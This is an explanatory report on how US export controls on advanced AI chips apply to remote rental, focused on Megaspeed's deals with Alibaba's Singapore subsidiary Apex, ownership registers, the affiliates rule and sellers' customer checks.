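A Chinese AI developer can train a model on chips in Malaysia by renting them over a network, without owning or importing them. Officials and lawyers call this remote access. US law mostly allowed it until November 2026, even for companies that needed a licence to buy the same chips. According to its internal records, Megaspeed had deals of this kind worth billions of dollars with a subsidiary of Alibaba.

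### How does remote training work?

The customer reserves chips for a fixed period, often paying a deposit, and receives login details. Its engineers copy their software and training data to the data centre, start the job and monitor it from their own office. When training ends, they download the model's weights, the numbers it has learned.

A model's weights are small compared with the equipment that produced them. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in less than two hours at a gigabit a second. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a licensing category for some model weights, but the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

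Customers also rent chips to run finished models, for example to answer users' questions, so a rental contract doesn't prove that the customer trained a model.

### When does US law allow it?

BIS took the view in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company that had lawfully bought H200 servers could therefore usually rent them to a Chinese developer without a licence. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that sellers might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

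The law was much stricter about buying chips than renting them. Companies based in China already needed a licence to receive advanced chips in any country, and so did foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent was based in China. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, would have needed a licence to buy a server for a Malaysian data centre, but usually not to rent the same server from a Malaysian owner.

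The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. In US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs.

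"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of chip performance. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. In theory, 760 H200s could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, so a developer willing to wait could train a model that was large by 2024 standards without exceeding the limit.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
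| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys advanced chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys chips to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer | Usually no licence | Licence needed, with case-by-case review |
| A Malaysian company buys chips to rent a smaller amount to a Chinese customer | Usually no licence | Licence needed because the chips are going to Malaysia |
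| A Japanese company buys chips to rent a smaller amount to a Chinese customer | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| A Chinese customer rents chips that never left the United States | Usually no licence | Apparently still no licence |

The remote access control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. An online retailer such as Alibaba could therefore rent many chips for its shopping sites, but it would need to keep that work separate from training a general model.

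A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share work over a network and operate as one. Spreading one training run across several sites would probably link them, because the chips have to exchange results. Splitting the rental works better for separate, smaller jobs.

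The control also applies if a data centre starts supplying a Chinese company above the limit after the chips arrive. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if neither took part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the legal status of deals made in 2024 and 2025 isn't entirely settled.

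Apex and Megaspeed face a further obstacle because BIS put both on the Entity List four days after the rule took effect. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing does not itself ban remote rental. But BIS seems unlikely to approve a large rental between two companies it has just listed.

### What would Congress change?

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November 2026.

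The bill would still matter now that the rule exists. The BIS rule applies when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so chips that stay in Virginia seem to fall outside it. A law that covered logging in could cover those chips. It would also be harder for a later administration to undo than a rule that BIS can rewrite.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That could help an honest provider that suspects a customer, but a provider helping its customer hide would have no reason to report it.

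### What did Alibaba's subsidiary pay for?

Alibaba set up Apex in Singapore in July 2023, and Apex became an early customer of Megaspeed, signing a service agreement in January 2024. Apex paid Megaspeed up to about US$474 million in advance on 18 June 2024, according to company records that Bloomberg found (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Customs records show that Megaspeed started importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

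A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for renting computing power. That is plausible, because young cloud companies often wait for a committed customer before buying expensive chips. But the timing would also fit if Apex had been paying Megaspeed to buy chips on Alibaba's behalf.

As security for Apex's money, Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix also pledged computer and network equipment to Apex on the day of the payment, and the pledge was still active in November 2026, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Lenders routinely ask for such pledges, but Apex would probably have needed a US licence to take possession of any restricted servers that this one covered.

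Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so it had a reason to interpret the evidence in the worst way. Reuters later reported that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance. That report supports Culper's claim about the scale of the payments, but it doesn't show that they were for anything other than computing power.

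### What is in the US$13.3 billion?

In December 2026, Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. The approvals total about US$13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which includes Reuters' list of the largest ones. That is almost three times Bloomberg's estimate of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's affiliates imported.

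The total includes refundable deposits, loans, data-centre leases and changes to earlier contracts, so it doesn't measure sales or hardware. One proposed lease, for a 100-megawatt site in Malaysia, adds US$781 million. About US$300 million is for cloud services that Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies agreed to supply to each other, so it brought no outside money into the group.

The same equipment can also appear more than once. In July 2025, Speedmatrix ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips for US$804 million, and another entry covers US$136 million of components for them. A separate US$1.1 billion agreement, listed among the Apex deals, is for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 modules, which matches the 16-bit speed of one Nvidia GB300 rack with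 72 chips.

These entries therefore probably describe the same racks, first as a purchase and then as a service for Apex. If so, equipment that cost US$940 million accounts for about US$2 billion of the total.

Two entries from March 2025 raise a similar problem, because one may have replaced the other, and adding them would then count some of the money twice. One is a refundable deposit of US$2.12 billion for 615 systems, and the other is for US$1.52 billion and 440 systems. Both changed an existing agreement that runs until March 2028. The Straits Times calls the US$1.52 billion entry a deposit, while AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) calls it an order.

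Each of the two deposits in the March entries comes to about US$3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix agreed to pay US$3.2 million for each GB300 rack, or US$3.8 million with the extra components. If the systems in the March entries were also full racks, the deposits would have covered roughly the whole price of the hardware. A customer that deposits that much is close to financing the purchase, even if it is renting the systems under the contract.

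Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some deals may have required. The records don't identify the end users, show any hardware reaching China or show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely. Megaspeed and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about the records.

### Who were the parties to the order for 2,248 servers?

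One entry is an order for 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker, for US$547 million. Reuters does not give the number of chips per server, but the usual eight is a reasonable assumption because the price, about US$243,000 per server, is close to the US$227,000 in the failed Thai order. The order would then include 17,984 chips, which in theory could repeat V3's training in less than a week. Their combined performance would be about 24 times the limit in the new remote access rule.

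Speedmatrix is the buyer of record and would have become the legal owner if Aivres delivered the servers. The beneficial owner is unknown because nobody has publicly said who owns Megaspeed's parent. The holder would be whichever data centre housed the servers. Megaspeed had agreements with several operators in Malaysia, including YTL, Bridge Data Centres and GDS, but the published entries don't connect any of them to this order.

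Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. A seller's ties to a Chinese company do not show who used the servers, and would not by themselves make a sale to Malaysia illegal. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to Reuters.

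The tenant may have been Apex, because another entry describes a US$445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the servers in the Aivres order. Reuters does not say that the entries concern the same machines. If they do, the US$445 million is probably a deposit or only part of the rent, because it is less than the servers cost.

Even a contract that named Apex might not identify who trained a model on the chips. Alibaba develops its own Qwen models and sells cloud computing to other companies. Its staff could have used the servers to train Qwen or to run a shopping assistant, or Alibaba could have rented them to another developer. To find out, an investigator would need Alibaba's record of which team or customer had the chips and what they ran on them.

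| Document | What it could reveal about the 2,248 servers |
|---|---|
| Aivres's invoice | The seller, the buyer of record, the hardware and the price |
| Malaysian import record | Whether the servers entered Malaysia |
| Data-centre lease | Where Speedmatrix planned to put them |
| Megaspeed's rental contract | The direct customer, perhaps Apex |
| Alibaba's allocation records or customer contracts | The team or company that used the chips |

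A licence application might not name every company using the chips either. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants to name remote end users. These would probably include Apex if it had rented the servers, but might not include a company to which Apex passed on the computing power. The rule also requires the companies receiving the chips to screen their customers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had also sold 32 racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for a data centre in Jakarta. The data centre's customer was INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai. Indosat's name would not have stood out on the purchase order, and only its arrangement with INF Tech connected the chips to a Chinese developer. A deal of that size would now need a licence under the remote access rule.

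### How do rental, concealed rental and diversion differ?

The order for 2,248 servers could have led to a lawful rental, a rental with a concealed customer, or diversion to China. The table assumes that the real customer is a Chinese company that wants all 2,248 servers.

| | Open rental | Rental with a concealed customer | Physical diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the servers | Malaysia | Malaysia | China |
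| What the seller hears | A Chinese company will rent them | The owner will use them, or rent them to someone else | They will stay in Malaysia |
| Position in 2025 | Usually lawful | Rental usually lawful, but the lie could be a crime | Illegal without a licence |
| Position since 19 November 2026 | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence |
| Most useful evidence | Rental contract and usage records | A comparison of the contract with what the seller heard | The servers' actual location |

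Concealing the customer is the hardest of these to classify. In 2025, a Malaysian company could usually rent servers to a Chinese developer without breaking American law. It could still have had a reason to hide the developer's name, because a server maker's compliance staff might have refused a legal sale if they learned that the servers were for a Chinese developer. Singapore's fraud law could apply to a buyer there that lied to get the sale approved, even if the rental was legal.

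The new control depends on what the seller knows, so a buyer could evade it by naming a tenant in Singapore and leaving out the Chinese company that owns the tenant. BIS tries to prevent this by requiring sellers and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The purchase record can look the same in all of these cases because the parties create it before anyone uses the servers. Speedmatrix would buy the same machines from Aivres at the same price whether it planned to rent them openly, hide the tenant or send them to China. A deposit from Apex would not show which plan Speedmatrix had, since a future tenant and a hidden buyer could both pay in advance.

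Megaspeed may also have handled some servers differently from others, so the Malaysian trade ministry's account of Speedmatrix and the American allegations about Shao could both be true. A batch of servers lawfully rented out in Johor for a year could still end up in China later, without any change to the original invoice.

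## Would company ownership records have exposed these buyers?

If the charges against Li Ming are right, an accurate ownership record would have listed Li as the person in control of Luxuriate Your Life. A similar record might have shown who is behind Megaspeed. Ownership records would have added little about Janford Realtor or Aperia, because prosecutors don't accuse either company of hiding its owners. In all four cases, the owner's name would not have identified the organisation that trained AI on the chips.

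Governments set up ownership registers mainly to catch money laundering and tax evasion. But several American export rules depend on who owns a buyer or where its parent company is based, and a register is one place a seller could look for that information.

### How does an ownership register work?

A beneficial ownership register is supposed to name the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company, whom an ordinary register of directors and shareholders may leave out. In the invented example, the entry for Birch Leasing should list Clara Voss, not just her nominee, Paul Marsh.

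A company usually has to find out who its beneficial owners are and report them. Most countries require it to list anyone who owns more than a set share, often 25%, and anyone who controls it in another way, such as through the power to appoint most of the directors. Without the second requirement, five partners with 20% each could all stay out of the record.

Registrars can check fairly easily that a named person exists, but confirming that the person really owns the company is much harder. If Marsh reports himself as Birch's owner, the evidence that he isn't may be a private agreement with Voss, which a registrar won't find by examining Marsh's passport.

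The international standard is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Since a revision in March 2022, it has called for each country's authorities to have fast access to accurate and current ownership information. Companies should hold this information, and so should a public body unless the country has another system that works as well. If a country sets a minimum stake for counting someone as an owner, it may not exceed 25%. Nominees have to disclose whom they act for. Countries should verify the information, but they may check low-risk companies less. They don't have to make the information public.

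FATF assesses countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses, which can make foreign banks warier of doing business there. It can't order a country to keep a register.

### What do the four registers record?

| | United States | Singapore | Malaysia | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Only some foreign companies registered to do business there | Most companies | Most companies | Most companies formed there, except listed ones |
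| Ownership threshold | 25% or more | More than 25% | 20% or more | More than 25% |
| Separate control test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where the record is | Treasury Department | Company and registrar | Company and registrar | Company |
| Who may see it | Mainly law enforcement; banks in some cases | Public agencies | Mainly public agencies | Law enforcement |

Singapore companies have had to keep a record of their controllers since 2017 and file it with the registrar since 2020. A controller can be a person or another company. Megaspeed's entry may lawfully stop at its parent, Swiftdata, because Swiftdata is a Singapore company with its own duty to report. An investigator would have to look up Swiftdata next.

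Since June 2025, Singapore has also required nominee directors and shareholders to tell the registrar whom they act for. The public can see that someone is a nominee, but only public agencies can see whom the nominee acts for. The requirement took effect after the sales in the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases, which ran from November 2023 to February 2025. Companies already had to keep their own lists of nominees then, but suppliers had no right to read them.

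Malaysia has required companies to report the person at the end of their ownership chain since April 2024, shortly before the first reported shipments to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix should therefore have reported whoever owned or controlled Swiftdata. If that filing and Swiftdata's own filing in Singapore were both accurate, they would name the same person. A difference would be a good reason to ask questions.

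In Hong Kong each company keeps the record itself, usually at its registered office, and must show it to law enforcement officers who ask. An officer can therefore ask one company who controls it, but can't enter a person's name and get a list of the companies that person controls. Fortune Global, the logistics company that ordered chips from Hao Global, should have such a record. If a Shenzhen company controlled it, as The Wire China's evidence suggests, the record should name that company as well as the listed owner, Wang Lei.

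### Why don't American companies have to report any more?

In most American states, a person can form a company without telling the state who owns it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to change this, and companies had to report from 1 January 2024 (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). The reports went to FinCEN, the part of the Treasury Department that deals with financial crime. They covered owners, officers and other people in control, and supporters expected them to help investigators uncover abuse of shell companies (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*).

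The reporting requirement had little time to work. Companies formed in 2024 had 90 days to report their owners, and older ones had until January 2025, but lawsuits delayed that deadline. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

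FinCEN will delete the information it has already collected about Americans, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still report, and they report only their foreign owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

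The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A Chinese citizen who sets up a Florida company to buy servers does not have to report anything to FinCEN, but a Singapore company that registers a branch in Florida might have to.

Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) warns that the Act may apply to domestic companies again. The Act remains law, so a later administration could presumably restore the reporting duty with a new rule, but it would have to collect the deleted records again.

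Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in August that the exemption would cut red tape "without compromising our national security". In November, he complained that Nvidia had sold to obvious pass-through shell companies. He was talking about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that an American register would not have covered because it had no registered business in the United States, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. The exemption matters much more for companies like Janford and Hao Global.

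### The 50% affiliates rule

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions did not cover a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too, so a listed company could form a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS noticed. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) tried to end this. From 29 September 2025, it automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies, directly or through other companies. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by some parties under sanctions.

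BIS took the method from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, which have used a 50% test for years. The calculation is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose Larch, a listed company, has a stake in Oak, a Malaysian cloud company, partly through a holding company called Maple.

| Ownership chain | Larch's real share of Oak | Does the rule cover Oak? |
|---|---|---|
| Larch owns 50% of Maple, and Maple owns 50% of Oak | 50% × 50% = 25% | Yes |
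| Larch owns 49% of Maple, Maple owns 60% of Oak, and Larch owns the other 40% of Oak directly | 49% × 60% + 40% = 69.4% | Probably not |
| Larch owns 35% of Oak directly, and another listed company owns 15% | 35% | Yes, because 35% + 15% = 50% |

The percentages in the first two chains come from Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), and those in the third come from BIS's own example. The rule works one link at a time. In the first chain, Larch owns half of Maple, so the rule treats Maple as if it were listed. Maple owns half of Oak, so the rule covers Oak too. In the second, Larch owns only 49% of Maple, so Maple's 60% of Oak doesn't count, and Larch's direct 40% isn't enough for the rule to cover Oak. BIS has not explicitly confirmed this result, but Davis Polk expects the agency to follow the Treasury's approach.

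Larch could therefore own more than two-thirds of Oak and the rule would probably not apply, while a 25% interest could make it apply to Oak. A test based on the real share would avoid this inconsistency, but a seller would have to trace every small holding in the chain.

Larch could also put one or two per cent of Maple in a nominee's name. That would not change who really owned the shares, so the rule should still apply, but a seller reading the paperwork would see 49%. BIS can penalise a seller who didn't know, because the rule imposes strict liability. A seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but not how much, must find out, apply for a licence or identify an exception that applies.

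The Affiliates Rule is based only on ownership. It does not cover a company that a listed party controls but owns less than half of, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. BIS still tells sellers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after six weeks, and set it to return automatically a year later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) now keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027, but gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, which seems the most likely explanation.

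Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about the sales in 2024 and 2025. None of the four companies in the test below was on the Entity List at the time, and nobody has alleged that a listed company owned half of any of them. The rule also doesn't cover American companies with listed owners, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*. It would therefore leave out Janford, whoever owned it, and Aivres, the Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, however large Inspur's stake is.

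### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 rule is based on the destination rather than on who owns the buyer. It starts with five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and the Commerce Department can add others, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The requirement also applies to transfers within those countries, as Morrison Foerster points out, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur can't pass a server to another company in the same city without meeting it.

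A licence requirement would have changed most of these cases. EconoTimes reports that the paperwork for ALX's shipments seemed valid when they left the United States. The same shipments would now need a licence, which a customs officer could ask to see. An order from Luxuriate Your Life or Megaspeed would have gone to officials who could ask who controlled the company. The requirement would have had less effect on Hao Global's first order, which Lenovo sold as a domestic purchase.

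Ownership does matter for the exception covering companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Under this exception, American cloud companies don't have to apply for a license for every server they install in Johor.

It also gives a dishonest buyer a reason to have an American parent. If the owners of Janford, a Tampa company, had set up a Malaysian subsidiary, a seller might have treated it as American-owned and shipped servers to it without a licence. A small office might not pass as a real headquarters, and the seller's required reports would leave a record. But the United States has stopped collecting ownership information about companies formed there, just as it has begun to give some of their foreign subsidiaries easier access to chips.

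A different headquarters test, in force since November 2023, applies to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that the test was still in force, after some sellers wondered whether it had lapsed when the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises sellers to investigate their customers' beneficial owners in order to comply.

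That is sensible advice, but a beneficial owner is different from an ultimate parent company. Suppose Clara Voss lives in Shanghai and owns Birch directly. Birch then has no parent company, and its headquarters may be in Singapore. An accurate register entry would name Voss but leave the seller unsure whether Birch needed a licence under this test.

### How would the four companies have looked in a register?

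The table assumes that each company filed a complete and honest entry. That assumption is generous, since a company that lies to its suppliers might also lie to a registrar.

| Company | Relevant register | Would the entry have revealed a hidden person? | Would that name have revealed the training party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | United States, before the exemption | No. Ho and Li allegedly owned and ran it themselves | No. The customers in China would not appear |
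| Aperia companies | Singapore | Probably not. Prosecutors allege no hidden owner | No. Sales invoices would be more useful |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Singapore | Yes, if Li controlled it as the police say | No, but it could have led to Li's other business contacts |
| Megaspeed | Singapore and Malaysia | Possibly, through Swiftdata's entry or the control test | No. The rental contracts name its customers |

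Luxuriate Your Life is the clearest case in which an accurate register entry would have exposed a buyer. Li allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee, and the entry would have contradicted him, but Super Micro could not have read it. The company could have bought an ordinary company profile, which lists shareholders and directors, but if the profile named a nominee, Super Micro would have learned nothing about Li from it.

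Megaspeed is harder to judge. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Alice Huang was one of the company's key controllers in June 2025. If that is right and her control met the legal test, she should have been in the register even if she owned no shares. The police can read the register, so they presumably know whom Swiftdata reported, but they have not said. Outsiders would learn nothing new from an entry that named only the director, Tan Yong Pong.

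Wei, the chief executive of the Aperia companies, allegedly received a large dividend, which suggests that he was also a shareholder. Finding his name in an ownership register would therefore not have been surprising. A search on Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which allegedly acquired servers from Aperia, might have been more useful because it could show whether anyone besides Shi Bingzhe was behind them. However, that search would take an investigator only one buyer beyond Aperia.

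### The case for registers

Registers are most useful to someone who already has a name. With a central register, an investigator who suspects Li can search for every company that reported Li as a controller or as the person behind a nominee. Shao, the fugitive in the Super Micro case, allegedly used several companies as fronts. A seller that has stopped one of them can't easily recognise the next, but an investigator who searches the register for Shao's name might find them all quickly.

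Banks can use ownership records too. A bank in Singapore that sees large transfers for a small company can ask who controls it and compare the answer with the customer's explanation. In the Luxuriate Your Life case, transfers allegedly passed through another company's account at OCBC. If the same person controlled both companies, that would have been an obvious connection. American banks have had to ask new company customers about their owners since 2018, so Janford's bank probably already had the names, and the money from China was a better clue than anything in a register.

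A false entry can also be an offence in itself. This would help prosecutors because, as with Singapore's fraud law, they would not need to find out where the servers went. In Hong Kong, a person who knowingly puts false information in the record can go to prison for two years. Failing to keep a proper record carries a much lighter penalty. In Singapore, the maximum fine for that is S$25,000, up from S$5,000 before June 2025. A fine of that size would not have worried a company that dealt in billions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Megaspeed did, but the threat of prison might deter a nominee, who has less to gain from the trade.

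### The case against

A nominee who is willing to lie can defeat a register fairly easily. Marsh would sign a form naming himself as Birch's owner, and every later search would return Marsh. Nominees who disclose their role don't cause this problem, but someone hiding purchases from the US government would look for one willing to lie. The police might still expose the lie by following the profits or reading messages, as investigators allegedly did at ALX, but their evidence would then come from bank records and phones rather than the register.

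A buyer could form a company, place an order, ship the goods and abandon the company before its first ownership report was due. A company formed in the United States in 2024 had 90 days to file that report, while Hsu needed only two days to turn Fortune Global's payment into a deposit with Lenovo. BIS cites the creation of new companies as a main reason for the affiliates rule, but the rule only helps if somebody can see who owns those companies.

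The largest gap in ownership records concerns customers who own no part of the company that buys the chips. Indosat, the Indonesian telecoms company, bought racks for a data centre that INF Tech used from Shanghai. Even a perfect record of Indosat's owners would not mention INF Tech, because it was only a customer. Apex's claim on Megaspeed's equipment would also be missing from an ownership register, because it came from a pledge and a rental agreement.

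Ownership information is more useful for investigating the tenant than the buyer. An investigator couldn't tell from the name Apex Enterprise Solutions that the tenant is linked to Alibaba, which develops AI models, but could tell from its ownership. The investigator would first need the rental contract, though, to know to look up Apex.

The customer checks in the November 2026 rule could make this search routine, and unlike the affiliates rule, they cover control as well as ownership. But private companies can't freely search the registers in Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong, and BIS complained in 2025 about "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". A seller in California has to buy company profiles, pay a specialist firm to trace the owners, or ask the customer.

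## Why did checks by sellers and inspectors miss the final user?

Sellers can check a buyer even when they can't search an ownership register, and in several of these cases they did. Lenovo asked Hao Global who would use its boards, Super Micro audited Company-1's warehouse, and Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a new customer. Some checks worked. Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed, and in the Zheng case a $170 million sale ended because the chip manufacturer could not verify the Thai buyer. But none of these checks is known to have identified an organisation training AI on the chips.

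| Check | What it examines | Who supplies the information | What the law asks of the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer review | The buyer's identity, owners and business | Mostly the buyer, plus company registers | Not to sell if it knows of a coming violation |
| End-user statement | The buyer's promise about use and destination | The buyer | Not to rely on a promise that known facts contradict |
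| Warning signs | Anything odd about the buyer or the order | The seller's own staff | To resolve them before shipping |
| Bank monitoring | Who pays whom, and how much | The bank's customers and other banks | Nothing, because the duty is the bank's |
| End-use check | Whether the goods are where the papers say | Officials who visit, with the buyer's help | To hand over records if officials ask |

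### What does a seller have to know?

US export law doesn't generally require sellers to find out who will use their goods, but it forbids a sale if the seller knows that someone will break the rules with those goods. Investigators can infer that knowledge if the seller ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance generally allows a seller to take the customer's word if nothing about an order looks wrong. If there is a warning sign, or red flag, the seller has to ask about it. If the answers don't settle the matter, the seller should hold the shipment or take the question to BIS. A reviewer who honestly notices no red flags therefore has much less to do.

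The Entity List is stricter, because BIS can fine a seller that didn't know its customer was listed.

### Nvidia's review of Megaspeed

Megaspeed sought to become an Nvidia customer in 2023. On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions under oath about Nvidia's customer review of Megaspeed, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026). A committee aide told Teter that an apparent shell company had taken over Megaspeed days before the review and that Megaspeed had no reported revenue. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Teter agreed the review "did not find any red flags".

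BIS's list of red flags includes a customer with little or no business background, and a company without revenue seems to fit. The lack of revenue could be innocent, because a new cloud company can't earn anything until it has chips to rent out. But a buyer with no income must be getting its money from somebody else, and a reviewer could have asked who.

Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, became a Megaspeed customer in January 2024 and made a large advance payment that June. Both events came after Nvidia's first review, so Nvidia could have discovered them only in a later one. Even then, it would probably have found a legal rental to a Chinese company.

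In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company's compliance team had found that Megaspeed belonged to a company based outside China, "with no China shareholders", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Ownership mattered legally because Megaspeed would have needed a licence if its parent company were Chinese. But the finding doesn't cover Megaspeed's customers, and Rizzo described the business as "a small commercial cloud", meaning a company that lets other people use its chips.

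### Signed statements

In an end-user statement, the buyer states in writing who will use the chips. The law did not generally require one, though BIS recommended in May 2025 that sellers of AI chips ask for one.

A buyer can lie, as Hsu did to Lenovo about both orders, or make a true statement that leaves out the final user. If Speedmatrix had certified that it would run its servers in Malaysian data centres, the statement could have been true while Apex rented every server.

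Buyers' statements about the final user are more useful after a diversion is discovered than for preventing one. Singapore's fraud charges rest on what buyers allegedly told their suppliers, and a seller with a signed form can show that it asked who the final user was. Being able to show this gives sellers a reason to collect forms without reading them very critically.

### The Commerce Department's warning signs

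BIS's general list of warning signs is old and covers every kind of export. Besides a thin business background, the signs include a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, a customer who turns down routine installation and training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Janford, for example, was a property company, so supercomputers didn't suit its business.

The list of warning signs works only if an honest person sees them. ALX allegedly shipped to freight forwarders, but because ALX was the exporter, the person best placed to notice the odd address was the one who had entered it. ALX's supplier may have seen only an ordinary sale to a company near Los Angeles.

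BIS published a separate list for AI chips in May 2025. In it, BIS tells sellers to look harder at customers formed after October 2022, when the controls began. If the equipment would draw more than 10 megawatts (about 1,000 servers with eight H100s each), sellers are also told to find out whether the data centre has the power and cooling for it.

The advice came too late for most of the sales in these cases, and Megaspeed would have passed some of the checks it recommended anyway because its company dated from 2015. The question about power is a better check because faking a believable data centre is much harder than forging a signature. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases to answer it.

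### What can a bank see?

American banks must report to the Treasury's FinCEN any transaction of $5,000 or more that they suspect involves a crime. In 2023, BIS and FinCEN gave banks a search term to include in reports about suspected export evasion, so that BIS could find those reports quickly. A bank can itself be liable if it finances a sale that it knows breaks the export rules.

A bank sees who is paying, which a server maker often doesn't. Apex's name would have been on its payments to Megaspeed, while a server maker's invoice would have named only Speedmatrix. But a bank doesn't know what is being shipped or where it ends up, and a large payment from one technology company to another for computing services is ordinary.

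Banks also can't warn the seller, because the law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a report. Lenovo's compliance staff could have been checking Hao Global's story while a bank in Texas had doubts about the company's deposits. Nobody has said publicly that a bank reported any of these buyers, but the reports are secret, so a bank may still have done so.

### The government's inspection

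An end-use check lets officials see the goods for themselves, either before they approve a licence or after a shipment arrives. Most sales to Southeast Asia needed no licence until November 2026, so officials could rarely visit beforehand, and for those sales BIS had no application listing what to look for.

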